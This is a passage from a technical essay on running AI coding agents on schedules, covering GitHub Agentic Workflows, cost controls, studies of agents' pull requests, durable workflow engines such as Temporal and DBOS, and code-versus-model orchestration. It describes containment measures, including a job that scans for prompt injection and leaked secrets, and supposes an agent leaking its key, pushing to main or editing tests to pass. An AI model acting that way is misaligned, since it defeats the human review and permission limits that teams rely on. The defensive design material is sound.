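The `cron` line starts the job at 2:00 UTC every day. The first three steps copy the code to the runner, install the project's libraries and install Claude Code. The last step runs the agent with a key for the model and a token for the repository. Anthropic also publishes an action, `claude-code-action`, that can replace the last two steps. The software company Intility describes a similar workflow it built for documentation in *Running AI Agents in Automated Workflows* (2026). When a developer merges a change, Claude Code updates the documentation, and the workflow proposes the result as a separate pull request.

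This takes about twenty lines, but the agent holds both the model key and a repository token that allows much more than opening the pull request specified in the prompt. It could print the key in a log or, unless the repository's rules prevent it, push a change straight to the main branch.

Many teams seem to set such limits loosely. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow files of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories for traces of coding agents and found them in 6,345, or roughly 3%. Among workflows that start from an issue or a comment, 85% restricted who could trigger them, but only 19% explicitly set the token's permissions. The others inherit the repository's default, which may be stricter or looser than the job needs.

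Agents in CI mostly review or sort other people's work. Ogenrwot and colleagues classified 38.4% of the workflows as review and 34.4% as triage, which means sorting and labelling issues. Only 5.7% wrote or changed code, so the nightly agent would be unusual.

### Separating the agent from its write access

GitHub built GitHub Agentic Workflows to address the problem of the agent holding the credentials. The tool became generally available on 28 October 2026, after previews in February and June (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A developer writes a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. The file starts with settings in YAML, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions to the agent in ordinary English. The command `gh aw compile` turns this file into a normal GitHub Actions workflow, whose name ends in `.lock.yml`,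 and the developer commits both files.

Once an event starts the workflow, several jobs run in order:

1. An activation job checks whether the event meets the workflow's conditions.
2. The agent job starts the chosen agent in a container with read-only access to the repository. The agent edits a local copy of the code. If it wants a pull request, it calls a tool that only records the request in an output file.
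3. A detection job uses a model to look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in the proposed changes.
4. A write job, which does have permission to change the repository, reads the output file. It discards any request that the frontmatter doesn't allow, cleans up the text and carries out the rest.

GitHub calls the permitted requests "safe outputs". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent's commits leave the first machine as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The write job fetches the latest version of the main branch, applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. If an engineer changes the billing code while the nightly agent is working and the two changes don't conflict, the pull request includes both. If they conflict, the write job applies the patch to the version the agent started from, and a person resolves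 the conflict on GitHub's website.

The nightly agent can still fix the wrong bug, but it has no token for pushing to the main branch, so the team no longer relies on the prompt to prevent that. The agent's container doesn't hold the model key either. A separate proxy adds the key to each request to the model provider, and another container holds the credentials for MCP servers.

Teams have begun moving to this design, though simpler ones are still more common. In the second quarter of 2025, vendors' ready-made actions made up 73.9% of the new agent workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues found. By the third quarter of 2026, their share had fallen to 42.1%, while command-line calls had risen to 27.6% and GitHub Agentic Workflows to 26.6%.

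### The nightly agent as a workflow file

In this system, the nightly agent might need only this file:

```markdown
---
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 2 * * *"
permissions:
  contents: read
engine: claude
max-turns: 60
timeout-minutes: 45
network:
  allowed: [defaults, python]
steps:
  - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
tools:
  edit:
  bash: ["pytest:*"]
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    title-prefix: "[nightly] "
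    draft: true
    max-patch-files: 5
    expires: 7
---

# Fix one failing billing test

Run the tests in `tests/billing`. If they all pass, call `noop`.
Otherwise choose one failure, find the cause and fix it.
Never change a test just to make it pass.
Run the tests again, then open a pull request explaining the fix.
```

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `cron: "0 2 * * *"` | Starts a run at 2:00 UTC every day |
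| `contents: read` | Lets the agent's job copy the code but not change the repository |
| `engine: claude` | Runs Claude Code |
| `max-turns: 60` | Stops the agent after sixty passes through the loop |
| `timeout-minutes: 45` | Stops it after 45 minutes |
| `allowed: [defaults, python]` | Lets the agent reach basic infrastructure and Python's package index, and blocks other addresses |
| `steps` | Installs the project's libraries with an ordinary script before the agent starts |
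| `edit` and `bash` | Let the agent edit files and run `pytest` |
| `create-pull-request` | Permits one pull request per run, the default, and no other change to the repository |
| `title-prefix` | Marks the pull request's title |
| `draft: true` | Opens it as a draft, whatever the agent asks for |
| `max-patch-files: 5` | Rejects a change to more than five files |
| `expires: 7` | Closes the pull request after seven days if nobody has merged it |

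The instruction to call `noop` lets the agent report that it had nothing to do. Without it, a nightly run with no work to do would be hard to tell from one in which the agent stopped before finishing.

Changes to the settings take effect only after a developer recompiles the file, but GitHub loads the English instructions at the start of each run. A developer can reword the task in the browser without recompiling, and the next run will use the new wording. Anyone who can edit the file can also redirect the agent, but only within the limits set in the compiled version.

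The defaults will sometimes block a legitimate fix. If the test fails because of an outdated library, the agent may need to edit `pyproject.toml`, which lists the libraries a Python project uses. The write job blocks changes to such files, to the workflows themselves and to files that instruct agents. The team can set the job to open an issue for review instead.

The pull request will also arrive without test results from the team's CI. GitHub doesn't start the usual workflows for a pull request made with the default token, because a workflow that triggered itself could run forever. To get independent test results by morning, the team has to store a second token and have the write job use it to push an empty commit. GitHub's *Triggering CI* describes using another token to create the pull request instead, but that grants more permissions than the empty commit needs.

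The file also leaves out the chat message, because the built-in outputs cover only things on GitHub. The team can add a custom job that runs after all the others, even if one fails, and posts the result with a link. A fixed sentence such as "Nightly run finished: failure" is more reliable than a message written by the model, because it comes from the job's actual status.

The safe-output rules don't cover a custom job like this, or an agent job that a developer has given direct write permission. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) concludes that the protection depends on how each workflow is configured. The chat job is fairly safe because the agent doesn't choose its text. If the team changed `contents: read` to `contents: write` for convenience, the agent could push code again.

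### Spending and the choice of agent

Besides Claude Code, the built-in choices are GitHub Copilot, which is the default, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and an agent called Pi. A team can switch by changing the `engine` line and supplying another provider's credentials. Copilot can run on the job's own token, with the cost billed to the organisation (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Each choice has its own harness, so the team would need to test the agent again after switching. Some settings don't carry over either. For instance, `max-turns` is a limit for Claude, and Copilot has a different one.

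GitHub measures model use in AI Credits, which cost one cent each, and by default a run stops at 1,000 credits, or $10. The nightly agent could therefore cost up to $300 in a thirty-night month, and the same workflow run hourly could cost up to $7,200. Teams with private repositories also pay for the runners. According to GitHub's *Cost Management*, runner time is billed by the minute and rounded up for each job. If the agent job takes 20 minutes and 10 seconds and four small jobs take 15 seconds each, the team pays for 25 minutes.

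Costs can rise without anyone noticing, because nobody is watching the runs. In April 2026, GitHub began logging every model call in its own workflows and built an agent to suggest savings. It compared "effective tokens", computed as

*m* × (*I* + 0.1*C* + 4*O*)

where *I* is new input, *C* is cached input, *O* is output and *m* is higher for more expensive models. GitHub changed nine workflows and published results for the five with at least eight runs before and after the change. Their use fell by between 19% and 62%. The workflows were handling real work, which varied from week to week, and GitHub couldn't measure whether the quality of the output had changed. In another workflow, use rose by 5%, apparently because the pull requests it had to check were larger.

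The largest saving came from fetching data with ordinary scripts before the agent started. The nightly team could go further by running the tests first and starting the agent only if one fails, so there would be no model cost on most nights.

Incorrect limits can also waste money. One of GitHub's agents had to run a compiler on files in a temporary folder, but its list of permitted commands didn't cover that folder, so it used 64 turns reading source code to work out what the compiler would have output. The `bash` line in the nightly agent's file could cause the same problem if the tests needed a second command.

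### What happens to agents' pull requests

The most encouraging results from agents inside CI come from the companies that developed the system, GitHub and Microsoft. GitHub (2026) describes how the team behind Aspire, a set of tools for building distributed applications, uses it for documentation. Each time the team merges a change to the product, an agent judges whether users need to know about it. If so, the agent drafts the documentation and asks an engineer who knows the change to review it. Over thirty days in May and June 2026, the workflow ran 396 times and produced 82 pull requests. The team merged all of them, with a median wait of 44.8 hours.

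An earlier version did less well. It documented internal changes that users would never see, and the team closed 9 of its 69 pull requests. The developers then tightened the definition in the prompt and added examples of changes to ignore.

GitHub reports that maintainers merged 57 of 59 pull requests from a daily documentation agent in the repository where it develops Agentic Workflows. According to Peli de Halleux of Microsoft Research, an agent that prepares version numbers and release notes had 22 of 28 merged. These are narrow tasks, and the people who judged the results had also set up the agents, so a team that wants an agent to repair billing code should expect more rejections.

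Larger studies cover agents' pull requests whether or not CI started the agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) breaks the same set down by task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of CI changes, but only 64% of bug fixes, the kind of change the nightly agent makes.

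The overall rate depends heavily on one product. Codex made 21,799 of the pull requests and had 82.6% of them merged, while the other four agents together had a merge rate of about 51%. The median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's. The higher rate doesn't prove that Codex wrote better code, because some developers may have checked its work before opening the pull request, and others may barely have looked at it.

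Differences between projects can also skew comparisons of merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests that agents wrote without disclosing it, a rate 8.5 percentage points higher than for people's. But within the same repository, the rate for these agents was 4 points lower than for people, so much of their apparent lead came from working in projects that merge nearly everything. For agents that disclosed their authorship, the rate was 10.4 points lower than for people in the same repository.

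A merge also doesn't show that anyone read the change, which matters because the case for CI relies on human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, and another in which only 35.7% of rejections were clearly the agent's fault. The merge rate can therefore overstate or understate the quality of agents' work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked merged code in 182 repositories. Where the share of changes merged without review was ten percentage points higher, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance on average. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review may have other problems that create maintenance work.

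The results are better for agent code that gets merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. The data end in November 2025, and current agents are considerably stronger.

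Merge rates leave out runs that never produced a pull request. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 562,877 logs from GitHub Agentic Workflows over ninety days and found that 31.7% belonged to failed runs. The agent didn't cause every failure. In one run, an agent was investigating a test failure when the model provider rejected its credentials. The harness retried once and then stopped. GitHub doesn't restart failed runs automatically, so unless somebody intervened, the nightly agent wouldn't run again until the following night.

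### Memory, time limits and noise

If a maintainer closes the nightly agent's pull request and comments that two customers need the unusual rounding, the next run starts on a new machine with no memory of this. It finds the same failing test and may propose the same fix. To avoid this, the team can have the agent search closed pull requests first, which requires another read permission, or record the rule in a file in the repository. A cache or an artifact can also carry notes between runs. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.1% of a sample of 288 workflow files included instructions for the agent to use memory from earlier runs.

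Every job also has a time limit. GitHub has long stopped jobs on its own machines after six hours, and teams often set much shorter limits. One workflow in the sample gives its agent 45 minutes and tells it to publish its results by minute 42. A long migration therefore has to be split into pieces that each produce a useful result. GitHub can hold the write job until a reviewer approves, but an agent with a question mid-job can't sensibly keep a machine running overnight to wait for an answer. It has to post the question as an issue and finish, and a later run has to pick up the answer.

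An agent that opens one pull request a night also gives maintainers about thirty reviews a month, and closing the bad pull requests takes time too. Workflows that respond to commands such as `/refresh` add clutter because GitHub starts a run for every comment, and most of these runs stop as soon as the activation job finds no command. Of the 1.6 million log archives that Khelifi, Li and colleagues downloaded, about 1.1 million were empty. In a sample of 2,900 empty archives, nearly all came from runs that had skipped every job.

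Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories remove their agent workflows from CI within three months and 44% within a year, but they didn't ask why. In some cases, an organisation removed workflows from dozens of repositories at once, and a project that moved its workflow to a shared repository would also count as having removed it.

### Starting one agent from another

If the nightly team wants a second agent to review the first one's fix, the new pull request won't trigger that agent, for the same reason that it doesn't start the team's tests. mathewsachin (2026), in *trigger copilot from github actions*, hit the same problem when assigning issues to Copilot's coding agent from a workflow and had to create a separate token. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* also requires a personal token or a GitHub App, which is a separate identity with its own permissions.

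GitHub Agentic Workflows has a safe output, `dispatch-workflow`, that starts another workflow, once per run by default. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together* gives an example of work that a single workflow can't do. An agent is told to create issues and then link to them in its pull requests, but the write job creates the issues only after the agent has finished. The developer has to split the work into two workflows, so that the second can find the issues that the first created.

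The maintainers of Microsoft's .NET runtime run three agents on separate schedules instead of triggering them directly, as Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues describe. One agent looks for CI failures every twelve hours and files issues about them. Another reads those issues and tries to fix the problems in draft pull requests. A third reads the maintainers' feedback each day and suggests better instructions for the other two. If one run fails, the issues are still there for the next. But a fix has to wait for the second agent's next scheduled run, and each agent has to check existing issues and pull requests to avoid repeating work.

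## The case for durable workflow engines and other external schedulers

A CI service can start the nightly agent on time, but it doesn't resume the work if the machine fails halfway. The simplest external scheduler, a timer, has the same limit. Cron, the standard timer on Unix-like computers, can start the agent from one line of configuration:

`0 2 * * * /home/agent/nightly.sh`

Suppose a team uses cron to run a script at two every morning. Cron keeps no record of the script's progress, so if the machine loses power at 2:20, the script starts again from the beginning the next night. The team could add a database to store progress, a notification service and code to handle half-finished runs. Phillip argues in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide published by Temporal, that the team would then be maintaining four systems to do one thing.

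### Scheduled runs from the model makers

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer schedulers. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describes the one for Claude Managed Agents, still in beta, which starts a new session on a cron schedule. Anthropic spreads the load by shifting start times, which can move a nightly job by up to nine minutes. Each attempt leaves a record of whether the session started, so a team can find a run that never started, even though it has no session trace.

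The timer does little to recover when a run fails to start. If a rate limit blocks the new session, Anthropic records the error and waits for the next scheduled time, which for the nightly agent is a day later. If somebody has archived the agent's environment, the failed run also pauses the schedule until someone fixes the problem and restarts it. Anthropic doesn't make up the runs missed during a pause.

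Claude Code's scheduled tasks, a separate feature, can also start when a repository changes or another program sends a request. Anthropic warns that a status of "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. The agent may still have run into a blocked website or left the bug unfixed, and the team has to read the transcript to find out.

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it. Codex has its own scheduler, but OpenAI's *Automations* explains that jobs on a local project run only while the Codex app is open, so a laptop shut at midnight would miss a 2 a.m. run. A Codex automation can also return to the same conversation each time, which suits a job such as checking a pull request for new comments.

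### How durable execution works

Unlike cron, durable workflow engines record which steps have been completed. In Temporal, a workflow function sets the order of the steps, and activities do the work that can fail, such as calling a model, running tests or sending a message. The team runs both on its own machines, in processes called workers, while a separate Temporal Service stores the record and hands out tasks.

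A much simplified nightly run has four steps:

```python
@workflow.defn
class NightlyFix:
    @workflow.run
    async def run(self, commit: str) -> int:
        error = await step(run_tests, commit)
        patch = await step(ask_model, error)
        number = await step(open_pull_request, patch)
        await step(post_message, number)
        return number
```

Here `step` is short for Temporal's `workflow.execute_activity` with a time limit. When the worker reaches the first `step`, it sends the Temporal Service a command with the activity's name and arguments. As Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains, the service writes an `ActivityTaskScheduled` event to the event history, an append-only log for this run, and puts the task in a queue. A worker takes the task, runs the tests and reports the result. The service then writes an `ActivityTaskStarted` event and an `ActivityTaskCompleted`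 event that holds the result.

Suppose the worker crashes just after the service has recorded the pull request's number. If the service gets no reply within ten seconds, the default timeout, it offers the work to another worker. The new worker has none of the old one's variables in memory, so it fetches the event history and runs the workflow function again from the first line, which is called replay. During replay, the worker compares each command with the history, as Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes. If the history already holds a result, the worker uses it instead of running the activity again.

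| Step | What the history holds after the crash | What happens on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | `run_tests` and the commit; the error "expected 10.00, got 10.01" | The worker reads back the error and runs no tests |
| Ask the model | `ask_model` and the error; the text of the patch | The worker reads back the patch and makes no model call |
| Open the pull request | `open_pull_request` and the patch; the number 482 | The worker reads back 482 |
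| Post the message | Nothing | The worker finds no matching event, so it posts the message |

A crash in the middle of an activity is harder to handle. If the worker had failed while opening the pull request, the history would show only that the service had scheduled this step, so the service would run it again and might create a second pull request. *L3M* (2026), which describes an agent system built around a similar log, also notes that an effect on the world and the record of its result are two separate operations.

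Temporal's competitors implement the same idea differently. DBOS is a library that writes to an ordinary Postgres database, with no separate orchestration server. It saves the workflow's input at the start, each step's output as the step finishes, and the final result. When the program restarts, DBOS finds unfinished workflows and calls each one again with its saved input. Any step with a saved output returns it immediately. Restate keeps a log, which it calls a journal, and replays it in another process after a crash.

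### Why an unpredictable model fits

Replay works only if the workflow function, which orders the steps, is deterministic. DBOS defines a deterministic workflow as one that invokes the same steps, with the same inputs and in the same order, whenever it has the same arguments and the same results from earlier steps. The steps themselves can return different results each time, so one of them can be a call to a language model. Once the engine has saved the model's answer, replay uses that answer instead of calling the model again.

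The same reasoning applies to a full agent loop inside the workflow function. Nobody knows beforehand which tools the model will choose, but on replay the function uses the recorded answers to repeat those choices. It restores a conversation of a hundred steps without calling the model again.

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), who have built a rival design at Meta, argue in *LogAct* that durable workflows fit agents poorly because developers must define the control flow in advance and supply an action that undoes each step. The first objection is too strong, because the developer of an agent loop has to define only the rule for choosing the next step, and the steps themselves can vary. The second is more serious, since a developer can write code that closes an unwanted pull request but not code that reverses every shell command a model might run.

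*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that simply rerunning a failed agent is unsafe because the model will produce different output and its tool calls may repeat their effects. It recommends logging every model output and tool response, as durable workflow engines do.

### Changed code, large histories and streaming

Temporal's walkthrough uses an example workflow to show how replay can fail. The workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. On the first run, it draws 84 and starts the timer. On replay, it draws 14, skips the timer and goes straight to the next activity. This doesn't match the history, so replay can't continue.

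New code can have the same effect. Suppose a nightly run is waiting for an approval over the weekend, and on Saturday an engineer deploys a version that checks the code's formatting before calling the model. On Monday the worker replays the run with the new code, which requests a formatting check where the history has a model call. By default, Temporal treats this as a temporary fault and keeps retrying. The run stays stuck until somebody corrects the code, and then it can continue. The team could also reset the run to a point before the change, but Temporal warns that this throws away model calls the team has already paid for.

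Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning, which keeps each run on the version of the code that started it. The team then has to keep workers running the old code until the last of those runs ends. In *How to manage growing code versions with long running workflows*, a post on Temporal's community forum, a user whose workflows wait weeks or months for clients' approval describes old workers piling up as the code changes. One reply suggests patching, which keeps both the old and new behaviour in one program, behind a condition. Patching needs fewer machines but makes the code harder to read.

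If the team rewords the agent's instructions during a run, replay may not detect the change, because the order of the steps can stay the same. Replay then returns answers the model gave under the old instructions, while later calls use the new ones. The team can avoid this by passing the instructions as workflow input, which Temporal stores in the first event of the history.

A long conversation can also exceed the limits on a workflow's history, which Temporal's *Workflow Execution Limits* sets at 51,200 events or 50 megabytes. Phillip estimates about eight events per activity, so an agent that makes one model call and one tool call in each pass could make about 3,200 passes before reaching the event limit. It will probably reach the size limit much sooner, because Temporal records each activity's arguments, and the argument of a model call is often the whole conversation so far. In that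 case, the history grows with the square of the number of passes. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes each, the history exceeds 50 megabytes at pass 112, and Temporal then terminates the workflow.

The usual remedy is Continue-as-New, which closes the current run and starts another with an empty history and whatever state the developer chooses to pass on. It also helps to compact the conversation, or to store it elsewhere and record only a reference. DBOS saves the outputs of steps but not their arguments, so its record grows only linearly with the length of the conversation.

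Continue-as-New is also a good time to change code, because the new run has no old events to match. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes an experimental option that moves a pinned run to the latest version at that point, and says the option suits agents that sleep for long periods while waiting for users.

Streaming fits less well. Users like to see a model's answer as it is generated, but a workflow receives a result only when the activity has finished. Temporal's experimental solution sends the text to the user's screen through a separate channel. If the model call fails halfway, the retry generates a new answer, so the user may see part of one reply followed by a different one. The workflow keeps only the successful reply, and the developer has to mark on the screen where it begins. The nightly agent doesn't need streaming because nobody is watching it run.

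### Waiting days for approval

Suppose the agent asks early on Saturday to delete an old branch, and nobody will look at the request until Monday. In a Temporal workflow, the agent can wait with a few lines of code:

```python
await workflow.wait_condition(
    lambda: self.decision is not None,
    timeout=timedelta(days=3),
)
```

When the worker reaches this line, it returns the task to the Temporal Service and is free for other work. The service keeps the history and the three-day timer in its database, so no process has to hold the run in memory. On Monday an engineer approves the request, and the team's application sends the decision as a signal, a message to a running workflow. The service adds the signal to the history and schedules a new task. A worker replays the history and continues from the line after the wait. According to Phillip, this works the same way whether the wait is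 five seconds or five months.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* gives each request an ID and ignores any decision with a different ID, so a late answer to an old request can't approve a new action. The example times out after five minutes by default, which would be far too short for a nightly agent.

A hosted session can also wait for an answer, but the workflow function can specify what happens if none comes. In Phillip's example, the workflow sends up to three daily reminders, asks a second approver when the deadline passes, and rejects the request if that person doesn't answer either. The procedure takes about 40 to 80 events.

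Microsoft describes the same pattern for its own engine, Azure Durable Functions, with a 72-hour limit. The application can shut down completely during that time. Restate saves the pending approval and the time remaining. The example in DBOS's *Human-in-the-Loop* also waits for days and survives restarts. But suspending a workflow so that it uses no resources while it waits is part of DBOS's commercial edition, so a team with thousands of waiting agents should compare prices.

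The run resumes on Monday with its variables as they were on Saturday, but the repository may have changed. If a colleague has pushed new work to the branch in the meantime, the engineer may not have meant to approve deleting that work. The workflow should check the branch again after the wait and, if it has changed, ask for approval again.

### Engines around the vendors' SDKs

A team doesn't have to write its own agent loop to use an engine. Temporal (2025) released the first public preview of its integration with OpenAI's Agents SDK in July 2025. The developer writes an ordinary agent and calls `Runner.run`, and Temporal's plugin turns each model call into an activity. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* sets out where each of the other parts runs:

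| Part of the agent | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| The loop and handoffs between agents | In the workflow function |
| A model call | In an activity |
| A tool made with `activity_as_tool` | In an activity |
| A tool made with the SDK's usual `@function_tool` | In the workflow function |
| A tool that OpenAI hosts, such as web search | At OpenAI, as part of the model call's activity |
| A request to an MCP server | In an activity |
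| A sandbox command, or reading or writing a file there | In an activity of its own (pre-release) |

A team that moves an existing agent to Temporal can easily miss the problem in the fourth row. A `@function_tool` that posts to the chat works normally at first, but it runs inside the workflow function, so Temporal doesn't record its result and every replay posts the message again. Any tool that reaches the network, a database or a file has to become an activity.

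Temporal also gives a model call 60 seconds by default and retries it if it takes longer. A model that reasons for two minutes before answering would time out on every attempt, and the team could pay for each one.

The integration doesn't support the SDK's local shell tool or its computer-use tool, because both rely on one long-lived process on one machine. It can save a sandbox's session details with the workflow, so a restarted worker reconnects to the same sandbox. Replay restores the program's variables but not the sandbox's files, which need a snapshot. To fork a run, Temporal pauses the workflow, takes a snapshot of the workspace and starts a second workflow with the same conversation. The nightly team could use this to try two fixes from the same starting point.

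Restate's integration requires slightly more work from the developer, who replaces OpenAI's runner with `DurableRunner` and marks tools with `durable_function_tool`. It can also store the conversation and stop two messages to the same session from running at once.

Some agents give the engine much less to record. If an activity runs `claude -p` and waits for it to exit, the history contains one long step, and if it crashes after forty minutes, the agent has to start over. A workflow that uses a hosted harness can avoid this by splitting the work into two activities. The first creates the session and returns its ID, which is saved in the history, and the second waits for the session to finish. If the worker crashes, its replacement reads the ID and reconnects. The waiting activity can also send regular progress reports, called heartbeats, so that Temporal detects a crashed worker before the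 time limit expires.

### What the engine costs

Temporal adds a service, a database and a group of workers to a job that one line of cron could start. The team can pay Temporal to host the service, but still has to run the workers. DBOS needs only Postgres, and its one write per step takes very little time compared with a model call of several seconds. With several servers, however, a failed server has to be detected and its workflows moved to another. DBOS sells a service called Conductor that does this and strongly recommends it in production. Teams that don't use it have to handle the coordination themselves.

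Developers also have to learn stricter rules. In a Temporal workflow function, they must use `workflow.now()` instead of Python's clock, and Temporal's own functions for random numbers and unique identifiers. The workflow function can't read files or call web services. Mistakes are easy to miss, because a workflow that reads Python's clock can pass every test in which nothing crashes. Teams should therefore stop a worker on purpose during testing and check that the run recovers.

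Hosted harnesses also do part of the engine's job now. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, can restart a failed harness from its own event log. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes this design as related to Temporal and DBOS, but objects that the recovery software runs inside one operator's infrastructure, which can fail too. A team that runs its own engine can still record the steps before and after a session, enforce a deadline and start a session with another vendor. If the whole job is one session, using the engine to record every model call a second time adds little.

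The benefit also depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a machine failure interrupts 1% of 45-minute runs. The nightly team would lose about one run every three months and could just start it again. A 24-hour migration lasts as long as 32 of those runs, so at the same failure rate about 28% of attempts would be interrupted. Each restart could repeat most of a day's model calls.

An engine's retries also help with faults that clear by themselves, if the retries continue for long enough. Phillip's policy for notifications allows five attempts, with waits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds between them. That would get the agent past a brief network fault but not an hour-long outage at the model provider. With a longer policy, the workflow could wait out the outage and continue from the last recorded step. But if the agent has misunderstood the rounding rule, replay will return the same wrong patch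 every time.

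## Should the program or the model decide the next step?

In Temporal's example of the nightly run, a program runs the tests, asks the model for a patch, opens the pull request and posts a message, always in that order. The model only supplies the patch and doesn't decide what happens next. In an agent loop, the model chooses the next step. The orchestrator is whatever chooses the next step or the next agent to run.

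If code fixes the order of the steps, the agent follows the same order every night, and an engineer can read it beforehand. But a program does only what its author thought of, so Temporal's simplified example never reruns the tests after the patch. A capable model would probably rerun them without being told, and it could change its plan if the failure came from an outdated library. But one night in fifty, while the team is asleep, it might also skip the second test run.

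### The same procedure as a graph and as a prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on three customer service procedures: booking a trip (14 steps), solving a problem with Zoom's video calls (14 steps) and processing an insurance claim (55 steps). Each procedure is written as a graph. Each node holds the instructions for one step, and the edges show which steps can follow it. At a few nodes the conversation can go several ways. In the travel procedure, for example, the agent has to judge whether it knows the destination, dates, number of travellers and budget. It then asks for what is missing, asks for clarification, presents some trips or ends the conversation.

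One version ran on LangGraph, a framework in which developers describe an agent as a graph. The orchestrator kept track of the current node and added only that node's instructions to the model's prompt. When a node had more than one outgoing edge, the orchestrator made an extra model call to choose between them. In the other version, the prompt contained the whole graph as text, and the model worked out which step it had reached.

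Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model played the customer without seeing the procedure, and a Claude judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which version produced it. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure, or 1,200 in all.

| Procedure | Version | Failed | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Whole procedure in prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
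| Travel | LangGraph | 24% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | Whole procedure in prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Zoom | LangGraph | 9% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | Whole procedure in prompt | 5% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |
| Insurance | LangGraph | 17% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |

(Calls, tokens and costs are averages per conversation.)

A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or lower for task success, defined as following the procedure to a clear end. The version with everything in the prompt also scored higher on average on every criterion in every domain, 15 comparisons in all.

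Claude's scores might be biased towards the way Claude writes without a template, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all the conversations again. Of the 15 comparisons, 11 significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured LangGraph. The difference in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared, so it probably came from the first judge's bias. The prompt still led in task success, accuracy and consistency, but its lead in task success was smaller for all three procedures, so the failure rates in the table may somewhat overstate the difference.

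The prompt version cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included the whole procedure. The extra cost per avoided failure was about 21 cents for travel, 26 cents for Zoom and 41 cents for insurance. Most companies would pay that to avoid mishandling a claim. These figures leave out caching, which would reduce the prompt version's cost more, since its instructions stay the same from one call to the next.

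Dennis and colleagues attribute the result partly to the model seeing only one node's instructions at a time, so its replies made sense at that step but lost track of the wider conversation. Routing also added errors. An insurance conversation needed about four routing calls, judging by the number of calls and turns. If each call were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right in 81% of conversations. A routing error early in a claim can lead to the wrong questions and then the wrong coverage decision.

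One of the published examples is weaker evidence than the numbers. In the excerpt, the simulated customer first describes €2,600 as the total budget for four friends and only later says it is the amount per person. Dennis and colleagues blame LangGraph's design for losing the per-person detail, but the agent could hardly have lost it before the customer provided it.

A larger limitation is that a model chose the path in both versions. LangGraph's program listed the possible edges, but a model picked one. The experiment therefore compares a model that sees the whole procedure with the same model seeing only parts of it, and does not test routing by ordinary code. A program could have checked whether the four travel details were present, or tracked the current step while still showing the model the whole procedure. Either design might have done better than the one tested.

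The agents also didn't actually book flights or pay claims, so the study can't show what happens after a crash, a duplicate payment or a refused permission. It didn't cover coding, and Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. Dennis and colleagues expect that orchestration may still help with outside systems, several different models, open-ended work or weaker models. Their longest procedure took about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of the context window, and a much longer one might leave too little room for the conversation.

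### Putting the steps in code

GitHub moved in the other direction in October 2026, when *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) introduced programs that set the order of the work and call agents only for the parts that need judgement. Copilot's existing `/fleet` command has a model divide the work among subagents and coordinate them, but in a dynamic workflow the code does this. For example, a workflow for investigating a service failure could collect the logs, have separate agents analyse different systems and combine their findings into a report, following the same steps every time.

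Code can also set the standard for accepting an agent's answer. In another of GitHub's examples, a program finds unresolved review comments on merged pull requests and asks two models whether each one still matters. It reports a comment only if both agree. Suppose each model wrongly flags 10% of the comments that no longer matter and catches 90% of those that do. If their errors were independent, the workflow would wrongly flag only 1%, but it would catch only 81% of the comments that matter. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so both rates would fall by less. The developer can see the rule behind this trade-off in the code and change it.

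In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) converted an older project for answering customer messages. One agent translates the message, a second judges whether the customer is happy, upset or neutral, and a third writes the reply. This sequence had been described in a separate instruction file, which Sizikov calls "a Markdown file that pretends to be a program". Copilot turned that file into JavaScript, so the order no longer depends on a model following instructions.

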